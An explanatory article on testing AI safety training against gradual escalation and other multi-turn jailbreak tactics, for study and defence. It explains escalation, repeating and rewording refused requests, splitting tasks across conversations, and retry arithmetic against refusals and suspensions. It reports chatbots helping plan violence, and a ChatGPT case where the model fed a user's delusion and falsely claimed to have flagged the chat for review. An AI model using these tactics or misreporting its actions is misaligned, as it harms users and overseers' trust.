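# Testing AI safety training against gradual escalation: threat models, turn counts and coverage in multi-turn red teaming

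## What gradual escalation is and how safety training is tested

Gradual escalation is a way to get a language model to help with something it should refuse. The user starts with requests that are acceptable on their own and moves in steps towards one that the model would probably refuse if it came first. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models to decline harmful requests, and most tests of that training have used single questions. A model can pass such a test and still comply with a harmful request later in a conversation, so evaluators now test whole conversations as well. This is a form of red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail.

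### Safety training and the safeguards around it

A language model trained only to predict text will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Safety training is the later training that teaches it to decline harmful requests or redirect them safely. Developers typically show the model examples of good replies, then have it write its own. People or other models rate these replies, and the model is rewarded for the better ones. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to standardise red teaming, describes the usual result as a model that identifies a request as harmful and refuses to carry it out.

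Newer safety training is less all-or-nothing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model loses reward for unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gains reward for being helpful, including indirectly, such as by steering the user to a safer alternative. A model trained this way will often answer part of a request. Testers therefore have to check separately whether the model refused and whether the user got anything harmful, two questions that used to have nearly the same answer.

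System-level safeguards sit outside the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations for particular violations in real time. When a classifier flags a violation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the reply, stop the reply, or warn or ban the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes similar layers: trained refusals, then classifiers, then detection after the fact. For trained refusals alone, OpenAI reports that, on its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (inputs built to get past safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

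Sources differ on where the model ends and the safeguards around it begin. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses "system safeguards" for whatever stops a person who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out, which would seem to include the model's own refusals. Mazeika and colleagues group the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation, with the model. These differences in vocabulary obscure which protections were running during a test. A failure rate from the bare model is evidence about training, while a rate from the public product also reflects everything around the model. The two rates can differ. For example, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the behaviour of its model Claude Mythos 5.1.

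### The single-turn test

The standard test starts from a list of things a model should not do. HarmBench has 510 of them, 400 in text alone and 110 that involve images. For one harmful behaviour, *y*, the tester prepares *N* prompts, which may be plain requests or disguised ones. The model, *f*, writes one reply to each prompt *x*ᵢ, with no conversation before it. A judge, *c*, compares the reply with the behaviour and returns 1 if the model produced it and 0 if not. The attack success rate is the average:

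ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

If 12 of 200 prompts draw out the behaviour, the rate is 6%. Testers then average over the list of behaviours.

Even in this simple design, testing choices can change the measured success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length they allowed for each reply could change the rate by up to 30% when the judge only searched for set phrases, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The choice of judge also affects the rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate, and then ran eight common judges on identical replies. Of 520 replies from Llama-3, an older model, one judge counted 1.9% as successes and another counted 7.7%.

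### Adding the history

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attack methods under equal conditions, write the multi-turn case like this:

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

*M* is the model and *t* is the turn number, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. At turn *t*, the tester sends the message *q*ₜ and the model returns the reply *r*ₜ. The upright bar means "given", and *H*ₜ₋₁ is the history of all messages and replies before turn *t*. Adding *q*ₜ and *r*ₜ to that history gives *H*ₜ, which the next turn starts from. The tester is trying to elicit the harmful behaviour *x*. The judge, *E*, may assess either the latest reply alone, E(rₜ, x), or the conversation so far, E(Hₜ, x).

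A single-turn test is the case where *t* is 1 and the history *H* is empty. Everything a multi-turn test adds is in *H*. The model can refuse the fifth message after one set of opening turns and answer the same message fully after another. Because the model writes half of the history, a tester who prepares all the messages beforehand does not know what reply the fifth one will follow.

After each reply, the tester can advance to the next turn, retry the current one with a reworded message, restart from an earlier point, or stop. A conversation reported as five turns may therefore have taken thirty messages to obtain. The turn budget, which is the maximum number of turns a test allows in one conversation, does not include retries and restarts, so these need to be counted separately. Zhang and colleagues found that these limits, together with the judge, changed which attack methods performed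 best. The denominator of the attack success rate also changes, to the number of harmful goals. The rate is the share of those goals for which the model gave at least one reply that satisfied the judge, however many messages that took.

### A ladder of severity

Grading each user message by how close it comes to the harmful goal, given the conversation so far, helps show what makes a conversation an escalation.

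| Level | The user's message |
|---|---|
| 0 | An everyday request with no bearing on the harmful goal |
| 1 | A general question about the subject |
| 2 | A more specific question that still has a harmless answer |
| 3 | A borderline request, which a careful reply would meet only in general terms |
| 4 | A request for part of the harmful result, which the model should decline or redirect |
| 5 | A request for the harmful result itself |

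In gradual escalation, the levels rise over the conversation, for example 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or, less evenly, 0, 0, 2, 3, 5. The model should help up to level 3 and stop helping at level 4, so it is an error to continue past that point or to refuse at level 1. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test set of conversations about images, checks for both errors with paired conversations. Each pair has the same first two user messages, but at the third, one conversation turns harmful and the other stays benign.

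Grading in context matters because a message can rank low on the ladder by itself but high within its conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives this as a reason for training the model to interpret requests in light of earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. The ladder grades only the user's requests, so the model's replies need a separate score. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety for Japanese-language models, shows a three-turn example in which the safety score of the replies falls from 10 to 1 out of 10 as the requests get worse.

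Four other patterns often go under the same name. On the ladder they look different.

| Pattern | Levels of the user's messages | Harmful goal from the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes |
| Repeating a request after a refusal | 5, 5, 5, 5 | Yes |
| Filling a long context | A long stretch of other text, then 5 | Yes |
| Splitting a task across conversations | 2 in one, 1 in another, 2 in a third | Yes |
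| Drift into danger | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | No |

### Repetition and long contexts

A user who repeats a request makes the full request at the start instead of building up to it. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested this on three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each conversation opened with one of two harmful prompts, and a second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pressing the request. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% at depth 11 and 15–44% at depth 101. Depth counts the messages of both sides, so depth 101 is the model's 51st reply. These figures call for some caution because one automatic classifier did all the judging and the later figures include conversations in which the model had already given in. Still, the pattern is clearly not escalation,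 because the classifier's ratings show that the simulated user's messages tended to get milder as the replies got worse.

Some of the apparent effect of pressure may be chance, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and can answer the same request differently. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated refused benign prompts four more times, most first refusals held up but a meaningful number did not. The same paper discusses an experiment by Meincke and colleagues that is closer to escalation, in which the conversation began with the model complying with a smaller request. The share of harmful requests not refused rose from 32.7% to 65.8% on GPT-5 mini and from 26.2% to 86.1% on Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 15.9 percentage points on Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 mini graded all of these replies,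 including its own, and partial answers counted as non-refusals, so the sizes of the increases are uncertain, though the differences between models are large.

Length can also change a model's behaviour without any pressure from the user. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) isolates this effect by adding up to 200,000 tokens of extra text to harmful tasks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). In preliminary runs, the agents' performance fell markedly from about 100,000 tokens and soon approached zero. This makes any very long test harder to interpret, because a model that can no longer follow the task may produce less harm without being any safer. An escalating conversation also gets longer as the requests get worse, so a tester who wants to attribute the result to escalation would need a comparison conversation of the same length that does not escalate.

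### Separate conversations and unplanned drift

A person can also split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and ask for each in a new conversation. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) models an attacker who does this using both a strong model with safeguards and a weaker one on the attacker's own computer. In the notation above, every conversation starts with an empty *H*, and none of the histories contains the plan. Safety training can do very little here, since each request may be one the model should answer. *Magnet* (2026) likewise identifies the lack of memory between sessions as the main weakness in monitoring and treats multi-turn interaction as secondary. Both papers favour detection that tracks a user across conversations, which is a system-level safeguard.

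Memory features partly blur the boundary between conversations. ChatGPT now carries short notes on serious safety concerns from one conversation into later ones, so for those users a new conversation no longer starts with an entirely empty history. OpenAI tests safety within and across conversations separately. Within long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so the percentages show that the same work affected the two situations differently, but they give little indication of how often the model still fails.

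In the remaining pattern, a distressed or deluded user and a chatbot reinforce each other over weeks of conversation until it becomes dangerous, without anyone intending an attack. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Declarations of romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot called itself sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. Safeguards may weaken over many turns, or these topics may keep people talking, but the logs are not enough to determine which. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models drift from their default character when vulnerable users confide in them, which is one possible mechanism.

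*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) turns logs of this kind into a test. It takes 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 users, replays each up to a given user message, and has a new model write the next reply. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases. When models were also given 350 more of the earlier messages, that rose to 41.1%. The automatic judge agreed with human raters only about 78% of the time, but the same judge scored replies to both short and long histories. The test measures 16 kinds of undesirable or protective behaviour. It has no attack success rate because there is no *x*, the harmful result that a user is after.

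### From single prompts to conversations

Single-turn test sets came first. AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests from 2023, was the set reused most often by the papers in Wan and colleagues' review, and HarmBench followed in February 2024. That April, three Microsoft researchers posted the first version of *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2025), which the computer-security conference USENIX Security published in August 2025. The paper describes a conversation that starts out looking harmless and escalates by building on the model's own replies, and it presents a program that runs this attack automatically. On a subset of AdvBench, the program beat earlier methods by 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro, both now long out of date. The paper mattered because a list of isolated requests cannot detect this kind of failure, and because automation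 made it possible to test for it at scale.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) credits early studies, including a 2024 study of human red teamers, with showing that defences designed for single prompts did not carry over to conversations. It lists gradual escalation as one of several multi-turn tactics. Some multi-turn tests still use the older lists of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues, for example, take their harmful goals from HarmBench and change only how the attack reaches them.

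According to Salmani and Lewis, most safety evaluations still use single turns, but the large developers now report both single-turn and multi-turn results. Anthropic says its multi-turn tests measure whether a model handles "gradual escalation, reframings, and context shifts appropriately". OpenAI reported in September 2026 that new safety training had made GPT-6 Astra more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". A model's results on the two kinds of test can differ. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests.

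## Who escalates gradually, and when that justifies multi-turn tests

Multi-turn tests cost more than single-turn tests and give results that are harder to interpret, so evaluators need a reason to run them. The usual argument has four premises:

1. People use these products in conversation.
2. A person can spread a harmful purpose over messages that each look acceptable.
3. Safeguards work best on openly harmful requests.
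4. Escalating gradually takes little skill or money.

If all four hold, a model could refuse every request in a single-turn test and still help a patient person cause harm. How far they hold depends on the person, so evaluators start from a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, what they want, what they can do and what they would have to spend or risk.

### People use chatbots in conversation

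*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of exchanges between ChatGPT and one user, Allan Brooks, who spent nearly a month in a delusion that the chatbot encouraged. Deliberate misuse can also involve long conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), an AI model gives meaningful help with cyberattacks only over dozens to hundreds of turns.

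Most use may not involve gradual escalation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes short exchanges as "common" and says that safeguards are more reliable in them. If short exchanges are common, tests with one or two turns already cover a large part of ChatGPT use, and long conversations will barely change an average failure rate. An evaluator who wants to know that average can reasonably run few long tests, but one who is worried about a few people doing serious harm needs more of them, because those people choose how long to keep going.

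The premise also establishes only that long conversations exist. That is a reason to test long conversations of some kind, but it doesn't suggest that the requests in them get steadily worse.

### A harmful purpose can be spread over acceptable messages

OpenAI treats gradual escalation as a problem in its own products. Its May 2026 description of how it handles sensitive conversations includes a user who shows subtle signs of harmful intent in one conversation and makes related requests in another, where they look benign. Under its account suspension rules, OpenAI may also act against an account over dual-use work (work with both legitimate and harmful applications) when it sees "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes".

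Some real cases seem to involve gradual escalation. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a May 2025 attack at a Finnish school in which a 16-year-old stabbed three classmates after months of using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and an operational plan. The attacker could have escalated gradually over those months, but could also have made openly harmful requests.

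Acceptable messages mostly get acceptable answers, which is a problem for this premise. On the severity ladder from the previous section, the person gets nothing the model should withhold until level 4, and a single-turn test can make that level 4 request directly. The earlier messages matter only if they change the answer to that request. Testers can easily check this by sending the same final request with and without the history and comparing the answers.

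Sometimes answers that are each harmless cause harm when combined, as when a person splits a task across conversations. In such cases, the model may have been right to answer every request, so a multi-turn test of refusals would not detect the problem.

### Safeguards work best on explicit requests

IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, obtained information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots that had at first refused. Gradual escalation could explain why the chatbots answered after refusing, but so could rewording the request or asking again. The example therefore supports testing beyond the first refusal more than it supports testing escalation in particular.

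Some models also do badly on explicit requests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write persuasive text on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without a jailbreak.

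An escalation test is a waste of money on a model that already complies with plain harmful requests. It would produce a very high attack success rate, which someone might report as a weakness in long conversations when a plain question would have worked. Testers should therefore try plain requests first. Escalation tests are most informative on the requests that a model reliably refuses when they come alone.

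### Escalation takes little skill or money

Anyone who can type can try gradual escalation. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* summarises a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN, in which researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and found that eight of ten popular chatbots would help plan violence. ASIS International quotes Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, as writing that a user could go from a vague impulse to a more actionable plan "within minutes". Automation reduces the effort further, since an ordinary language model can write the messages.

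A researcher posing as a 13-year-old still has a researcher's knowledge. Professional testers know what a harmful answer looks like and roughly when the model will refuse. A real novice may not know which intermediate questions will lead to a harmful answer, or whether the answer is any good.

Testers also don't face the consequences that real attackers do. When OpenAI detects a user planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to human reviewers, who can ban the account and may refer an imminent threat to the police. A person with a real plan has to weigh that risk with every message. Authorized testers don't have to, and testing the bare model removes the risk, so both kinds of test make escalation look less risky than it is.

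Asking the same thing again is cheaper still, and it requires no plan. A lazy attacker would presumably try that first.

### How often real people do this

There is clear evidence that people use chatbots to prepare violence. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism (2026), which tracks terrorist use of the internet, had counted over 30 publicly known cases of people getting operational help from AI for terrorism, extremist violence or mass attacks. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

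Those figures count incidents but don't show what share of attackers escalated gradually. The man behind the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas, for example, used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on evading the police, according to ASIS International. He could have done that with direct questions. Public cases also come mostly from people who went on to act, so trackers leave out people who gave up after being refused or whose accounts the developer closed in time.

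A reliable estimate of how often misuse escalates gradually would require developers' logs. A developer could take a random sample of accounts suspended for misuse, grade each user message on the severity ladder, and count how many conversations escalated gradually, how many opened with the full request, and how many just repeated it. The sample would miss people the developer never caught, but it would still be much better evidence than a few dozen notorious cases.

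Without a figure for how often people escalate gradually, the case for multi-turn testing has to rest on what a particular kind of person could achieve by escalating. That may be enough for severe harms, where a single success matters. Frequency matters much more for everyday misuse, because escalation tests take time away from testing things people may do more often.

### A persistent person with little skill

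Someone who wants help with an attack, has no special training and uses whichever chatbot is on their phone usually has time to spare. They will probably reword a refused request, come back the next day or switch to a competing chatbot before they plan a careful sequence of prompts.

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, come close to testing for the low-skill user. They ran multi-turn adversarial tests on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in English and French, covering six of the seven kinds of harm in a proposed Canadian online safety law. They also separated the consumer website from the developer interface, which matters because the low-skill user will use the website, with whatever system-level safeguards the company has added.

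Two findings from Steel and colleagues should affect how people report such tests. A single update to Gemini left its overall failure rate about the same while the rates for some harms rose and others fell, so the overall rate alone would have hidden the change. Some products were also already safe against attacks that defeated others. Because a person can switch products for free, the public's protection from this user depends partly on the weakest chatbot on the market, which no test of a single developer's model can measure.

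Testers for this case should have no specialist knowledge and should use the public product from an ordinary account, with all safeguards running. The turn budget can be modest. Testers should record every retry, restart, warning and suspension, because this person would face the same obstacles. They should also run plain requests and simple rewordings with the same number of messages. If those work as well as escalation, the problem is persistence in general, and fixing escalation alone won't help much.

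### An expert seeking help with severe harm

Unlike a non-expert, an expert can tell a good answer from a bad one and may need a lot of help before the model adds anything to what they could do alone.

OpenAI uses the second point to decide which attacks to worry about. The argument in the GPT-5.6 system card, which OpenAI published in July 2026, goes roughly like this:

1. Meaningful help with cyberattacks comes from a model working as an agent over dozens to hundreds of turns.
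2. If each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's cost rises exponentially.
3. So jailbreaks that are specific to one task matter less than universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without redesign.

Suppose a task takes 50 turns, the attacker needs a fresh bypass at each one, and each try works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all 50 turns without a failure is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, which seems to strongly support OpenAI's position.

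If the attacker can retry a failed turn without penalty, and each try has a 90% chance of working, a 50-turn task takes 50/0.9, or about 56, tries on average. That is about six more messages than if every turn worked the first time. If each try worked only half the time, the task would take 100 tries on average.

If every failed try sends the attacker back to turn 1, the expected number of tries grows exponentially with the number of turns. For a task of *n* turns, with a success chance of *p* per try, it is (1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)pⁿ). At a 90% success chance, a 50-turn task takes about 1,930 tries and a 100-turn task about 376,000. If the attacker can instead retry the failed turn without losing progress, those tasks take about 56 and 111 tries.

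Reality is probably in between, with some failures going unnoticed and others getting the account suspended. Let *d* be the chance that a failed try ends the run for good. The attacker then passes each turn with probability *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), and the probability of passing all 50 turns is that number raised to the 50th power.

| Chance that a failed try ends the run | Chance of completing 50 turns |
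|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 100% | 0.5% |

*Each try works 90% of the time.*

So the argument depends almost entirely on what happens after a failure. OpenAI says that accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may get a closer review, tighter blocking or a ban. It also reports that its monitoring caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity on a deliberately hard test set. But if the system only blocks a message it catches, the attacker has just had one more failed try. To judge the argument, we need to know how often attackers lose their account or their progress after failed tries, and the card's account of enforcement doesn't include that figure. For ordinary users, a block is meant to be a small nuisance, and OpenAI offers them a quick retry on a less capable model.

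Another gap is that needing a jailbreak specific to one task doesn't mean needing a separate one for each turn. A jailbreak could be useless for any other task and still hold for all 50 turns of this one, which is all this attacker wants. Gradual escalation might work this way. In the attack that Russinovich and colleagues described, each step builds on what the model has already written, so compliance at turn 10 could make compliance at turn 11 more likely. The attempts would then not be independent, and the 0.5% would be far too low. Dependence could also work against the attacker, if earlier refusals make the model more suspicious or clutter the conversation until the work suffers, as OpenAI expects. The arithmetic can't settle this, but a test could if it continued after the first success and recorded how often the next turn needed a new bypass.

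Universal jailbreaks are still a reasonable priority because they save the attacker from having to find a new jailbreak for each request. The UK's AI Security Institute found some for cyber misuse in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6. But the length of a task alone isn't enough reason for a developer to dismiss task-specific jailbreaks.

OpenAI makes a similar argument for biology and states its key condition. It expects the main route to severe harm to be "persistent probing" for dual-use content, and it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated troubleshooting, so frequent refusals or bans would meaningfully hinder them. Bans might do so, but refusals alone seem a weaker barrier here than in cyber because laboratory work is slow. Someone who needs ten answers over several months has time to spend an afternoon rewording each question.

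Current tests cover parts of this case. One OpenAI jailbreak test has simulated attackers "probe, adapt, and escalate over the course of a conversation", but it runs on the model without the full production safeguards, and OpenAI calls the results directional. The test is fine as a check on one layer, but it doesn't measure *d*, because the model can't suspend anyone by itself.

Testing against an expert attacker requires a long task on the complete system and testers who know the field. They should score whether the task was completed, because one prohibited reply may be of little use to an expert. For each turn, they should log how many tries it took, what the safeguards did after each failed try, and whether an earlier success carried over. Account suspensions should be enabled during the test. If the developer turns them off so that testers can keep working, the report should include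 whether and when the account would have been suspended.

### Someone manipulating an AI agent or a team of agents

In the two cases above, the attacker is the user. An AI agent that runs equipment or handles email also receives messages from outsiders, who may want it to do something harmful without ever asking it for prohibited text.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated nuclear power plant. In each run, one language model plays all five agents in the control room, including a senior operator with final authority and an adviser who reviews decisions independently. The attacker can only send them messages, through four channels that represent an outsider, someone impersonating staff, a compromised supplier and a compromised helper agent. A session lasts up to ten turns. After each turn, the attacker gets a short summary of what the message triggered and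 can adapt the next one.

The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, the basic conditions that keep a plant safe. An attack succeeds if the plant loses any of them. This avoids a problem with most multi-turn tests, which need a judge to decide whether text was harmful enough.

Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models, sending each model the same messages in the same order. They also had an attacking model write new messages against two of the four, which produced 574 valid sessions for each.

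| Model running the control room | Recorded attacks, all strategies | Recorded attacks, gradual escalation | New attacks, all strategies | New attacks, gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.4% | 4.9% | 23.7% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 12.2% | 37.5% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 7.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 11.4% | 12.2% | not tested | not tested |

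*Share of sessions in which the plant lost a critical safety function.*

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks like the safest of the four models on recorded attacks, but it does clearly worse than GPT-5.4-mini on new ones. One likely reason is that recorded attacks don't adapt to the model's replies. If the model answers the second message in a way the original attacker never saw, the third message may no longer make sense, and the attack fails without the model having resisted it. This should affect gradual escalation more than most strategies, because each step relies on the last.

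However, the gap between the two tests does not isolate that effect. The recorded set is a curated selection that lacks one of the eight plant and safeguard configurations in the larger test, and Lee and colleagues warn that some of its attacks came from sessions against a particular model. The escalation figures for recorded attacks also come from small samples, with between two and five successes in 41 sessions. The comparison still shows that a low replay rate is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who adapts.

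The recordings are better for comparing models on identical input. No recorded session defeated all four models, but 50 of the 149 defeated at least one. Models with nearly the same overall failure rate failed on different attacks, so the averages are almost useless for choosing between them. An operator making that choice would want to know which attacks are plausible at the plant.

The safeguards also affected the two models differently. Across the new attacks, turning on all ten optional safeguards cut the attack success rate from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4-mini. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 36.4% to 38.5%, a change small enough to be noise. In one configuration, adding the adviser cut GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 33.3% to 43.1%. As the adviser, Claude approved many of the requests that GPT-5.4-mini vetoed. The results for this configuration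 come from 72 sessions per model and one random seed, so the exact effect sizes may not replicate.

NRT-Bench makes a good case for testing agents against an attacker who adapts, but its case for testing gradual escalation specifically is more mixed. In the new attacks, impersonating someone in authority (37.8% and 54.2%) worked better than escalation against both models. The simulator can also run single-message attacks, but the published comparisons are between multi-turn sessions, so they don't show how much of the risk came from having ten turns.

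For an agent, testers should copy the system that the operator will run, including its permissions and safeguards, and attack it through the channels an outsider could reach. They should adapt their attacks anew to each model. They should include escalation as one of several strategies, alongside a baseline of single messages, and score what happened to the system. Recorded attacks are still useful for checking whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability.

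### A distressed or radicalising user with no plan to deceive

Some conversations get worse without anyone trying to defeat a safeguard. The user may be suicidal, deluded or increasingly absorbed in an extremist grievance. Such a user isn't following an escalation schedule, a rule for how far each message should move towards a harmful request.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages over a long period. OpenAI gave no numbers, and it has since replaced the models it was describing.

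OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has since reported a 65–80% reduction in undesired responses, and The Decoder reported the company's figure of more than 95% reliability in longer, challenging conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI described risk that becomes clear only over time, and reported the gains within and across conversations given in the previous section. Those tests used conversations built to resemble high-risk situations, so they can show that the new training helped, but not how often ChatGPT fails people actually in such situations.

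OpenAI also checked whether the notes that carry safety information from one conversation to the next made ordinary chats worse. Users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. This check matters because a model could get a perfect score on distressed users by treating everyone as distressed.

The Brooks transcripts show some failures that a test of single replies would miss. ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he finally asked it to report what had happened, it claimed to have flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team and received a reply with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. Adler also reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these transcripts, so the problem seems to have been detectable by software. This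 is one person's experience with a May 2025 version of ChatGPT, but it is still a good reason to test what happens after a safeguard flags a problem.

Radicalisation raises the same issues, but there is more disagreement about what counts as harm. *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), by the extremism research group ISD, assesses how general and companion chatbots respond to antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes one of the conversations, in which the companion chatbot Nomi gradually conceded to a user who blamed feminism for harming men. After ten exchanges it wrote, "I will no longer defend feminism." A test that grades only the user's requests would have missed this change in the model's position.

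The Christchurch Call Foundation and the civic technology group Digital Public Square built the Elevate benchmark for conversations like these. The foundation grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice explain that few earlier studies had looked at long conversations on violent extremism, and that existing tests concentrated on the deliberate production of extremist content. Their test starts with a message that a vulnerable person might send, based on open-source research. A simulated user then talks to the chatbot, and judges score the conversation. A panel that includes people who work with those leaving violent extremism checks whether the scenarios are realistic.

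Mackenzie Rice, who helped lead the project, says in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) that the team tested 11 chatbots with two kinds of scenario. In one, the user wants information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or hold something back. In the other, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making it more extreme. The second kind needs its own criteria because refusing to talk would be a poor response to someone with a grievance. A chatbot fails a conversation when a majority of the judges fail it. The team decided against requiring unanimity because people disagree about where harm begins this early in the process. That is sensible, but it makes a failure on Elevate more debatable than the loss of a safety function in NRT-Bench.

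Radicalisation through chatbots is "exceedingly rare", according to an analysis published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Very rare events can still affect many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users, so rarity alone doesn't rule out expensive tests. These tests begin with a person who is already at risk and measure how the chatbot treats that person, so their failure rate is not the chance that a chatbot will radicalise someone.

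Tests for this case need either simulated users who behave like vulnerable people and aren't trying to break the model, or replays of real conversations that people have agreed to share. Simulated users can react to a new model's replies, while real logs are more believable. Conversations should run much longer than in the low-skill case and continue into later sessions if the product has memory. Judges should score every reply, including whether the model made a belief more extreme unprompted. Testers should also run conversations with people who are only venting or curious, to see whether the model overreacts. If a safeguard triggers, they should check what help, warning or human review the user actually gets.

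## Whether a conversation adds risk beyond extra attempts

Multi-turn tests usually find more failures than single-turn tests, but this may be because the tester has more chances. Someone who sends five messages has five opportunities to get a harmful reply, and five single-turn attempts might have worked just as well. The extra failures therefore don't by themselves show that safety training becomes less effective during a conversation.

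Extra attempts can help a tester because a repeated request sometimes succeeds by luck and because a refusal gives the tester information that can improve the next message. A tester could get both benefits by opening a new conversation for each attempt. Only a continuing conversation also gives the model the history *H* defined earlier. A conversation therefore adds risk beyond extra attempts if the model is more likely to fail with that history than without it, given the same number of attempts.

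If the conversation history weakens refusals, developers need to train and test on long conversations. If extra attempts explain why multi-turn attacks succeed more often, developers could find most of the same failures by repeating single-turn tests, and limiting repeated attempts might help more than new training.

### What repeated tries alone would achieve

Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

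P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try has a 5% chance of success, five tries have a 23% chance of at least one success. A multi-turn success rate that counts any harmful reply will therefore rise with the number of turns, even if the model is no more likely to comply on later turns than on the first.

*AutoAdv* (2025), which describes a program for automated multi-turn attacks, reports 86% success over five turns and 35% with a single turn. It attributes the improvement to adaptation and to an apparent erosion of the model's defences. But if each try had a 35% chance of success, at least one of five independent tries would succeed about 88% of the time, so these two rates alone are not evidence of erosion.

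A gradually escalating conversation has fewer real attempts than turns. For example, one that goes through levels 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 of the severity ladder contains only two requests that the model should decline. If each has a 5% chance of success, the two together have about a 10% chance, compared with 23% for five direct requests. If escalation succeeds as often as five direct requests, it has done better than two attempts alone would predict.

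### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, using 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 multi-turn conversations. The table applies the formula to some of their single-turn rates. The last column gives *k*, the number of independent tries at which the formula would produce the multi-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate | Predicted rate for five tries | Tries needed to match |
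|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 10% | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 13% | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 22% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 63% | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 88% | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 75% | 2 |
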